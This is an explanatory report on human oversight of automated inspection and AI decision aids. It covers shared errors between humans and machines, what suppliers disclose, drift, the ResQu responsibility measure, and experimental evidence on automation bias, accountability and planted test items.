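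Two checkers also make errors on the same cases because one influences the other. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which a language model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. They recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's.

The person's catch rate also changes when someone moves the threshold, so a rate that a supplier measured at one threshold doesn't hold at another. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. At a border gate, such an error lets the wrong person through. The volunteers caught some of the false matches, but fewer of those that would have passed at stricter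 thresholds, because those faces look more alike. Their success also varied between algorithms of similar accuracy. The volunteers hadn't seen the algorithms' decisions, so deference to a machine can't explain the decline. The researchers chose the most similar pairs in each range, which makes the results closer to a worst case than to an average day at a border.

The last row of the table, in which the person sees only flagged items, describes many real workstations, including most of the hood cell's operation. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checks in the US food assistance programme under this arrangement and with ordinary reviews added. When staff reviewed only the cases that AI had flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached their error target, even if the AI caught every error it was capable of detecting. When staff also did ordinary reviews, 25 reached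 it, even if the AI caught only 60% of those errors.

Measuring the overlap requires a paired test, in which the person and the machine judge the same items separately. In a hypothetical example from Amoei and colleagues, a hospital tests 1,000 cases and finds that the clinician errs in 9.5%, the model in 7.5% and both in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would err in only 0.71% of cases, so the actual overlap is about twice as large. They suggest rejecting a system if the overlap exceeds, for example, 1.2 times the figure for independence. This test is demanding even for a pair whose errors are independent. By their calculation, such a pair would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

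A factory can usually manage with a rougher test. The supplier collects 20 defective hoods that its detector missed, and the deployer mixes them with sound ones for an inspector to check. An inspector who finds these defects no harder to spot than others should miss about two, while one who tends to miss the same defects as the detector might miss 12. The supplier needs about 400 defective hoods to collect the 20, since the detector misses one in 20. False alarms need a separate test, since they may not overlap the way misses do. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), one pair of AI-text detectors raised false alarms on the same texts about as often as chance would predict, but their misses coincided more often than that.

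### What the supplier should disclose

An overall accuracy figure can hide the number the deployer needs. Suppose 80% of defective hoods have black glass and the rest have white. If the detector catches 99% of the black ones but only 79% of the white ones, its overall sensitivity is 95%. If a plant then switches entirely to white hoods, the miss rate will rise from 5% to 21% without any change to the system. A useful disclosure would include at least the following:

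| What the supplier discloses | Example | What the deployer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by condition, with sample sizes | Misses 1% of defects on black glass and 21% on white, from 300 defects of each | Have someone inspect the white hoods by hand |
| Known failure conditions | Cracks within a centimetre of the edge; direct sunlight | Fit a blind, check edges separately |
| What the confidence score means | Of items scoring 0.7, 30% turned out to be defective | Apply the cost rule when setting the threshold |
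| Age and origin of the data | Images from one plant, taken in 2023 | Retest any glass or coating introduced since |
| The human check it assumes | One operator, 60 hoods an hour, flagged regions only | Staff the station to match, or redo the safety case |

The supplier must give the information in terms the deployer can observe. In Hawkins's example, the stop-sign detector meets its required score until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the testers' scale. An engineer can use that figure to compare models, but a fleet manager deciding whether to send cars out on a foggy morning needs the limit expressed as visibility in metres.

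Confidence scores help less with kinds of defect the model has never seen, as in the study of electric shavers. As a partial remedy, Hawkins describes checking each image before classifying it and rejecting it if it is too dark or noisy, or if the camera appears damaged. The wider system can then switch to a safe state. The equivalent in an inspection cell is to report a third result, "could not inspect", and send the hood to a person. The supplier should disclose how often this happens, because it determines how many people the deployer needs.

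Amoei and colleagues advise hospitals to buy a product only if the supplier provides a signed dossier of how it fails, access to its logs, and the right to run it silently on their own cases before staff see any results. A supplier worried that the dossier would help competitors could provide it under a confidentiality agreement, and the deployer needs to know only where the product fails, not how it works. EU law requires some disclosures for high-risk systems.

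### Updates and drift

A safety case describes one version of a system in one set of conditions, and both can change. The supplier may release an update, or the deployer's operating conditions may move away from the test conditions while the software stays the same. Engineers call this second kind of change drift. It can come from a new glass supplier, an ageing lamp or a different mix of products.

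EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that the developer has "frozen" at the time of approval, not ones that keep learning in use. Freezing stops the model from changing unnoticed but does not address drift. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore also covers work after release, including collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and retraining the model, followed by new validation and approval.

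The supplier is best placed to handle updates. It should number each version, rerun the same tests by condition, and report what got worse as well as what improved. The deployer sees the goods every day, so it is best placed to notice drift. It could detect much of this drift by running a fixed set of 59 known defective hoods through the cell each month. At 95% sensitivity the detector should miss about three of them, so nine misses would be good reason to stop relying on it and call the supplier. The deployer also needs to send the supplier the misses it finds, or the next version will have the same weakness.

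An update can improve the detector and still make the line less safe. Suppose the new version misses 4% of defects instead of 5%, but the defects it misses are so faint that the inspector misses 90% of them instead of 60%. The share of defects that gets past both rises from 3% to 3.6%. Amoei and colleagues call this "complementarity drift" and recommend a new paired audit after any material version change. They concede that these audits will be hardest where suppliers update often. A deployer that can't repeat the audit every month should take fewer updates.

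### The instruction that a human must verify

A supplier could avoid much of this work by writing "a human must verify every result" into the instructions, which would make every miss look like the operator's mistake. The sentence is easy to add, and it may even reduce the testing that a regulator expects. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but that a tool people rely on without such verification should qualify to a level that matches the risk.

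An operator who looks only at flagged regions verifies the results neither "fully" nor "independently". At 30 seconds a hood, verifying every result takes 83 hours per 10,000 hoods, while checking only the 219 flags in the earlier example takes less than two. A supplier that advertises the shorter time but requires full verification in its instructions is promising a saving that operators who follow those instructions won't get. EASA similarly writes that simply placing a human in the loop "is not enough", and suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

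Suppliers can fairly reply that they can't hire the deployer's staff or slow its line, and that some hazards can be controlled only on site. If a supplier has shown, and clearly stated, that operators catch 40% of the detector's misses when they inspect whole hoods at 60 an hour, a deployer that runs the line at 120 should be responsible for any drop in that rate. The English standards allow this transfer of responsibility. It is legitimate because the supplier has tested the condition and the deployer has agreed that it can meet it.

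The deployer's safety officer should therefore treat a required human check like any other component and, before buying the system, ask for evidence that it works. The supplier should be able to say who performs the check, what they can see, how long they have, and how many of the machine's misses they caught in a trial. If it can't, the deployer should assume that the check catches none of them and use the machine's 5% miss rate in its safety case. Whether a court would let the supplier rely on the instruction after an accident is a separate question.

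## Measuring how much of the decision the operator makes

A trial with known defects can show how many of the detector's misses an operator catches, but not how much the operator's decisions depend on the detector. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, built the Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model to measure this dependence. It scores the operator's causal responsibility, in the graded sense, from 0 to 1. The score does not measure role responsibility, liability or blame.

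### Entropy and the formula

The score is based on entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. If an operator stops half of all items and an onlooker can't tell which half, each decision is as uncertain as a coin toss and has an entropy of 1 bit. If the operator stops only 10%, an onlooker who always guesses "go" will usually be right, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If the operator passes everything, the entropy is zero. For a choice between two outcomes, one of which has probability p, the entropy is

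h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Let Y be the machine's classification and X the operator's action. H(X) is the entropy of the action for someone who doesn't know what the machine reported, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once they know. Douer and Meyer define the operator's share as

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X).

The score is the fraction of the uncertainty about the operator's action that remains once the machine's result is known. If the operator always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and the score is 0. If the operator's actions are unrelated to the machine's results, the score is 1.

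An analyst can calculate the score from a log of the machine's results and the operator's actions, using H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of X and Y together. Douer and Meyer also give a more general version for systems that carry out part of the action themselves. This version replaces X with the action finally carried out, and Y with everything the machine measured, inferred and selected. It reduces to the simple formula when the machine only reports "go" or "stop" and the operator makes the final decision.

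### Two operators with the same machine

Suppose a machine reports "stop" for 100 of every 1,000 items and "go" for the rest. One operator overrides 2% of the "stop" results and 2% of the "go" results. Another overrides 20% of the "stop" results and 5% of the "go" results.

| Step | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Items stopped when the machine reports "stop" | 98 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
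| Items stopped when the machine reports "go" | 18 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Entropy of the action after a "stop" | h(0.02) = 0.141 | h(0.20) = 0.722 |
| Entropy of the action after a "go" | h(0.02) = 0.141 | h(0.05) = 0.286 |
| Average of the two, weighted by how often each result occurs | 0.141 | 0.1 × 0.722 + 0.9 × 0.286 = 0.330 |
| Items stopped in total | 116 of 1,000 | 125 of 1,000 |
| Entropy of the action for someone who can't see the machine's result | h(0.116) = 0.518 | h(0.125) = 0.544 |
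| Score | 0.141 / 0.518 = 0.27 | 0.330 / 0.544 = 0.61 |

The first operator scores 0.27 despite changing only 20 results in 1,000, because stops are rare and a few extra ones matter. Of this operator's 116 stops, 18 were the operator's own idea. The score is a share of the uncertainty, not of the decisions, so it would be wrong to tell a court that this operator "made 27% of the decisions".

### What an ideal operator would do

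These scores describe what an operator did. Douer and Meyer also calculate the score of a perfectly rational operator, who has some evidence of their own and knows exactly how good the machine is. To measure how well the operator and the machine can each tell the two kinds of item apart, they use d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average readings for the two kinds, in standard deviations. Unlike the share of defects flagged, d′ doesn't change when someone moves the threshold.

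The ideal operator starts from the base rate, updates it with the machine's result, and decides how much evidence of their own they need to stop the item. They need little if the machine's result is "stop" and a lot if it is "go". As the machine improves, these two standards move further apart, until almost nothing the operator sees can change the decision. The machine's result then predicts the operator's action, and the score approaches 0.

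Their example is an automated weapon in an area where 20% of the objects it detects are real targets.

| How well the machine discriminates | Ideal operator's share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third as well as the person | Almost 100% |
| As well as the person, both poorly | 60–80% |
| As well as the person, both well | 40–60% |
| More than twice as well as the person | Below 20% |
| More than three times as well as the person | Close to 0% |

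The calculation assumes that the person's evidence is independent of the machine's. If the same items are hard for both, the person adds less, and the person's ideal share of the decision should be even lower.

The table also assumes that the operator and the designers agree about how bad each kind of error is. If they don't, the operator's share rises, because the machine's output fits the operator's decision less well. With a machine three times as sensitive as the person, the share is below 10% when both require similar evidence before choosing "stop", but 40–50% when their standards differ by a factor of more than ten. A supplier could therefore raise the operator's share by choosing a threshold that doesn't suit the deployer, so a larger share doesn't by itself mean that the system is better.

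Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control can produce the same score. The formula uses only the machine's results and the person's choices, and a rational, attentive operator makes the same choices whether "go" requires pressing a button or leaving it alone. Douer and Meyer note that the formula doesn't account for time.

Inattention can make the in-the-loop and on-the-loop scores differ. Suppose an operator would follow the same machine on every item but is distracted on 2% of them. On the loop, the machine's result still takes effect, so the score is 0. In the loop, 18 of the 900 "go" items never get approved. If the log records them as stops, the score is 0.24, even though the operator has contributed no judgement.

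### Testing the model on people

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the ideal scores with what people did in two laboratory experiments. In the first, 60 students played quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items (40% of the total) tended to be longer than sound ones. A red or green square showed how a machine had classified the item. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a sound item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

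Half the students saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart (d′ of 1), and the other half had an easier task (d′ of 2.3). Every student worked with a weak machine (d′ of 1) and a strong one (d′ of 2.3). They did 100 trials with each machine, and the first 50 were mainly for learning.

The second experiment gave 30 more students the hard task and two strong machines. One had a threshold that suited the students' costs. The other's threshold was apparently set to avoid misses, since it flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of sound ones.

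| Experiment | Student | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| First | Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| First | Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| First | Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Second | Weak | Strong, suitable threshold | 12% | 43% |
| Second | Weak | Strong, unsuitable threshold | 73% | 85% |

The model ranks the six situations well. Its predicted averages have a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones, which Douer and Meyer take as evidence that it can predict behaviour. But a correlation can be high even when the predicted values are far from the measured ones, and the model was badly wrong about weak students with a strong, well-set machine. In both experiments, these students took nearly four times the share of the decision that the model predicted.

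Those students overrated their own ability, and their larger share of the decision made the decisions worse. In the first experiment, they and the strong machine together achieved a d′ of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the square.

The students had a fairly accurate sense of how much they had contributed. Their ratings rose and fell with their measured share, although their opinion of the machine influenced the ratings more than their actual contribution did.

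The model would probably be less accurate in a factory. The students learned whether they were right after every trial, and 40% of their items were defective. A hood operator who sees 20 defects in 10,000 items and rarely hears about a miss has much less chance to learn how good the machine is.

In a later experiment, reported in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) put 60 students in pairs, where one did the hard version of the task while the other watched from behind. Both judged the first student's share of responsibility similarly overall, but they explained bad outcomes differently. Those doing the task tended to blame the machine rather than their own limits, while the observers gave too little weight to what the machine could do. A manager who reviews an operator's error is in the observer's position.

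More recent studies mostly examine how responsible people feel or seem, not the formula itself. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Of six possible actions, an AI left six, four, two or one available. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever the person chose. People with one available action felt less responsible than the others, but those with two, four and six did not differ significantly.

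Feelings of responsibility apparently depend on whether people have any real choice, but the highest possible ResQu score falls as options are removed. If people used all six actions about equally often overall, the score would be 1 with all six available, at most 0.77 with four, at most 0.39 with two, and 0 with one. An operator who feels responsible may therefore still have had most of the decision made for them. A designer could exploit this by leaving operators a token alternative. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that they shouldn't satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

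*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the roles of a human and an AI in a harmful scheme, so that each made an equivalent contribution. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause and more to blame. For partially automated cars, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) proposes measuring both how drivers behave and how much control they feel they have. This seems wise because drivers' sense of control can easily fail to match their behaviour.

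### An operator with a share of zero

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli dairy. A sensor in each of 30 milk tanks alerts the control room when the tank is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports that a tank is empty when it still contains milk, so pressing the button ruins the milk.

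An alert is correct 99.975% of the time. Operators estimate that they can tell from memory whether a tank is empty about 90% of the time. Even if the operator remembers the tank as full, there is a 99.775% chance that it's empty. Climbing up to look delays production by 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels, while flushing a tank with milk in it costs 5,040 on average. For an operator who suspects a false alert, the comparison is

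- cost of looking when the tank is empty: 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748 shekels
- cost of flushing when it isn't: 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels

The best policy is therefore to flush after every alert. The machine's result then completely determines the operator's action, so the operator's share is zero.

Douer and colleagues told five people at the dairy a story about a false alert. In it, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier and was out of the room. The operator obeyed the alert, and the dairy lost about 2,000 litres of milk. The dairy's real operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility. Its real shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible for not calling to check, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings. Douer and colleagues call these responses anecdotal.

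The managers are partly right. A full tank lasts four hours on average, so anyone who knew that this one had been full half an hour earlier had good reason to doubt the alert. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes that the operator's memory is equally informative every time. But the operator in the story may not have known, and calling about every alert would mean about 3,900 calls a month to catch one fault. It would make more sense for the dairy and its supplier to add the time each tank was last filled to the control screen, which the operator can't do.

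The dairy paper misprints the numerator of the expanded formula as H(X,Y) − H(X) instead of H(X,Y) − H(Y), and the papers on the two sets of student experiments have the same mistake. With the misprinted formula, the two operators in the worked example would score 0.18 and 0.47 instead of 0.27 and 0.61. The published results seem unaffected. The correct formula gives the 73% predicted for the unsuitable threshold in the second experiment, while the misprinted one gives about 48%, and the dairy operator's share is zero with either formula.

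### Judging a single past event

The ResQu score is an average over many decisions, but an investigator usually has to explain a single decision. Douer and Meyer (2023) add two measures for a single event, one for the information behind the decision and one for the action.

The first compares three estimates of the probability of a defect: one from the machine's result alone, one from the operator's own evidence alone, and one that combines them correctly. The further the combined estimate lies from the machine's, relative to its distance from the operator's, the larger the operator's share of the information. The formula is

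share = D(combined, machine) / [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, operator)],

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are.

The paper's worked example can be adapted to a factory where 20% of items are defective, an unusually high base rate. The machine reports a defect, which alone puts the probability of a defect at 72%. The operator looks at the item and sees strong signs that it is sound, which alone would put the probability at 1%. Combining the two gives 8%. The distance from this combined estimate is 0.58 for the machine's estimate and 0.16 for the operator's, so the operator supplied 0.58/0.74, or about 79%, of the information, despite generally being the worse detector.

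The second measure is how reasonable the action was, given what the operator knew. In the example, the operator gains 10 points for a correct decision and loses 10 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss. If the item has an 8% probability of being defective, passing it has an expected value of 7.6 points and stopping it −8.4. The operator, who supplied most of the information, overrules the warning and passes the item, which turns out to be defective. Passing it was still the better choice, so it gets the maximum reasonableness score of 1.

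That verdict seems right, and it shows why an investigator needs both measures. The reasonableness score is less reliable for the second-best action. That action scores e^(−d), where d is how much lower its expected value is than the best action's, so the score depends on the units. In one of Douer and Meyer's close cases, the second-best action scores 78%. Writing the same payoffs in units a tenth the size would make every number ten times larger and lower the score to about 9%. Investigators should therefore report the difference in expected value itself.

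### Random errors, redundant checks and the duty to look

The score measures only how much the operator's actions differ from the machine's results, not whether the differences are sensible. An operator who follows the machine but presses the wrong button 2% of the time scores 0.27, the same as one who corrects it 2% of the time after careful inspection. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 1. A deployer that set its operators a target score would reward arbitrary overrides, so the score is useful only alongside a count of how many overrides were right.

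The formula also misses redundant checks. It credits the operator only with what the machine's results can't explain, so everything they agree on counts towards the machine. An operator who inspects every hood and always agrees with the detector therefore scores 0, the same as one who follows the detector without inspecting any, even though the first would notice if the detector failed.

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) divides the credit differently. It defines the human contribution to AI-assisted writing as the information that the person's input shares with the output, divided by all the information in the output. If the operator's final action counted as the input, every hood operator would score 100%, because that action settles the outcome. Both methods are valid, but this one measures how far the operator's action determines the result, while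 the other measures what the operator adds to the machine. A lawyer could choose whichever suits the client, so anyone who presents a score as evidence should have to explain what it leaves out.

The measure also assumes stable conditions. Suppose an operator follows the machine completely in the morning but, when tired in the afternoon, departs from it 4% of the time. With the machine from the worked example, the score is 0 for the morning and 0.43 for the afternoon. Pooling equal numbers of items from each gives 0.27, which describes neither period. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times. A deployer could also calculate it separately for each software version and shift, provided there are enough stops in each.

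The most serious objection is that operators who neglect their duties get lower scores. An operator who stops looking at the glass, whether through laziness or automation bias, will follow the machine more closely. If a low score were an excuse, operators could use their own neglect as a defence. The reasonableness measure has the same weakness because it takes the operator's information as given. For an operator who never looked and knew only that the machine had reported "go", passing the hood was reasonable on that information, but the operator was still at fault for not looking.

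A theory of blame therefore has to account for what the person should have known. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) assigns blame according to what each party knew or should have known, and adjusts it for the expected cost of deciding differently. This is a better fit for the duty to check, but somebody still has to decide what an operator should know and how much checking costs, which are the points the parties are most likely to dispute.

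The ResQu score can still help if an investigator compares the operator's measured share with the ideal share for the same job. If an ideal operator with the same eyesight, lighting and time per hood would have a share of 0.5, but the measured share is 0.02, the operator was probably not looking. The investigator should then find out whether that was a choice or the result of the line's actual pace. If the ideal share is also 0.02, even a perfect operator could hardly have changed the results, and the deployer shouldn't have relied on the operator as a safeguard.

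## How operators use automated findings in practice

Experimenters test whether operators check a machine's results by giving them some wrong results, along with other evidence that those results are wrong.

### Acting on wrong results and trusting silence

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator acts on a wrong result, either without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a hood operator scraps a sound hood because the screen flags a reflection. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the machine reported nothing, as when a hood operator ships a cracked hood because the screen shows no flag.

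*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment with eighty students. They kept a simulated aircraft on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. It gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the instruments were always right.

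Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Warning operators that a machine makes mistakes is therefore not enough, since these students expected mistakes and still didn't check.

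The aid improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84. A deployer comparing those totals would reasonably buy the aid, but might not notice that operators using it had begun to miss events that people without it almost always catch.

### Ignoring alarms after too many false ones

After many false alarms, operators can also start to reject correct results, as happens with alarm fatigue in intensive care units. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calls rejecting information from an algorithm "algorithmic aversion" and describes it as the opposite of automation bias.

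Overriding automated advice often makes the result worse. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in about 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always followed the advice.

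The same operator can distrust flags and trust silence, because false alarms are easy to notice and misses are not.

This complicates the choice of threshold. In the earlier example, a threshold that flags 10% of sound items instead of 2% reduces the detector's own misses but adds 800 false alarms per 10,000 items. If the operator then wrongly clears 20% of the flagged defects instead of 5%, the line ships about four defective items instead of two.

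### Wrong suggestions in medical imaging

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each one, a supposed AI system suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

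| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison doesn't show how they would have done without a suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. Average accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the very experienced group would average about 71% correct. If they behaved the same way with a system that was wrong 2% of the time, they would average almost 82%.

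Studies of pathologists have found smaller effects. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a crossover trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. The AI result they saw was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those 120 (10%) a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting it. Diagnoses improved with AI more often than they got worse.

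AI advice did slightly more harm than good in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. They switched from their initial answer to the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments. These switches corrected 29 errors and introduced 38.

The evidence on whether experience protects people from automation bias is mixed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group had only three readers, so the difference from the mammography result may be chance. Another possible explanation is that experts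 know the normal variants that look like aneurysms, while neighbouring BI-RADS categories are harder to tell apart.

The strongest evidence that AI can help comes from a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial compared AI-supported mammography screening with standard reading by two radiologists. The AI helped radiologists find cancers and determined whether one or two of them would read each examination. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Screen-reading workload fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

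These figures measure how the radiologists and the AI performed together. They do not show how often a radiologist deferred to a wrong result, so automation bias could still have been considerable. At least one radiologist also read every examination, so a hospital that let the AI clear low-risk examinations on its own could not rely on this trial.

### Doctors with a chatbot

Training people in the limits of AI does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

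Doctors given some flawed AI recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Only half of the first group's recommendations were flawed, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to look at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

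AI advice can improve diagnosis even when clinicians don't change it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested 70 clinicians, some of whom saw the AI's opinion before giving their own and others after. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not do clearly better than the AI alone. The clinicians' corrections and their mistaken changes may have roughly cancelled out. If so, a clinician's sign-off adds little accuracy on average, although it could still prevent some serious errors.

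### Whether accountability makes people check

After the mammography study, Dratsch suggested that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had tested this on students in a simulated flight task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability can therefore change behaviour, at least when people expect to answer for accuracy and can check the machine by looking at another part of the screen.

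A later experiment supports the same conclusion. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a visual search task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters had made accountable.

The result for professionals is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already found in 1998 that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but that is weak evidence that the feeling caused the checking, because a conscientious pilot is likely to do both. Imposing accountability may also have made little difference because the pilots already felt accountable.

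Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may not make them check automated findings more thoroughly. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of software for selecting job applicants, tested this with 93 people, who saw a suitability score for each applicant and could open more detailed information to verify it. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, people verified the scores more thoroughly when they learned that the system made errors, but not when they learned that they were responsible for the decision.

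*Check the box!* distinguishes responsibility, the duty to complete a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision. This distinction may explain the different results. A form that says the operator is responsible assigns a duty, but an operator who expects a supervisor to ask how they checked a particular finding has a reason to check it. No experiment here compares the two directly on the same task, so this remains a plausible explanation. A registered experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is testing how accountability for AI errors affects reliance and runs until December 2027.

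Accountability can also make deference worse if it applies only to overrides. The EDPS warns that operators may hesitate to overrule a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. If operators have to explain every hood they stop against the system's recommendation, but none that they pass on its recommendation, the easiest course is to follow it. A supervisor should therefore ask about a random sample of decisions, including those where the operator followed the recommendation.

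Pay and targets matter for the same reason. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that badly designed incentives lead even perfectly rational people with complete information to rely too much on AI. For example, at the miss rate given earlier, an operator on the hood line who spends 30 seconds checking each unflagged hood would work about 82 hours to find one miss. If the factory pays for throughput, the operator loses money by checking, and the threat of discipline after a rare complaint may not outweigh that loss.

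### Judging before seeing the machine's result

Amoei and colleagues' advice to record one's own judgement before seeing the machine's has some experimental support. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this with people in Spain who judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from an AI. Those who saw the AI's wrong assessment before judging were less accurate than those who judged first.

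People can still abandon a judgement after recording it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 38 cases, and in all of them they had already made an estimate. But the record lets an investigator see that the operator was right before seeing the automated finding, and lets a deployer count how many answers changed from correct to wrong and from wrong to correct.

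The main drawback is that the operator must examine every item, which takes 83 hours per 10,000 hoods in the earlier example. A deployer could instead hide the result for a random 5% of hoods, which would take about four hours to examine. This would test whether operators can still find defects unaided, but it would protect only those hoods.

Even when operators judge an item before seeing the automated finding, their judgement may not be fully independent of the machine. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated medical task later made the same kind of errors without it. New operators should therefore learn from items with independently confirmed answers, not from the detector's output.

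### Planted test items

People are worse at finding things they seldom see, and airport screeners seldom see real threats. Airport security makes targets more frequent with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system gives immediate feedback by showing whether it was a test.

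Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport. In each test, software planted an image of a prohibited item in an X-ray image of a bag. Screeners' scores predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that the scores measure a useful skill, although it doesn't show how much the planted images improve that skill.

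A fair score needs many tests. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, experts recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. If a test with reliability r₁ becomes k times as long, its new reliability is

r₂ = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁].

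Reaching 0.8 therefore takes about 170 tests, and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. At this airport, where 2.9% of bags contained a planted image, a screener would have to examine more than 13,000 bags to complete 390 tests, so a manager who disciplines a screener after a bad week is mostly reacting to chance.

Planted images take up screeners' time because screeners must examine the bag again once the system removes the fake item. The images can also look unrealistic. The score counts only hits, so a screener who reported a threat in every bag would get full marks, which is why managers also need the false-alarm rate.

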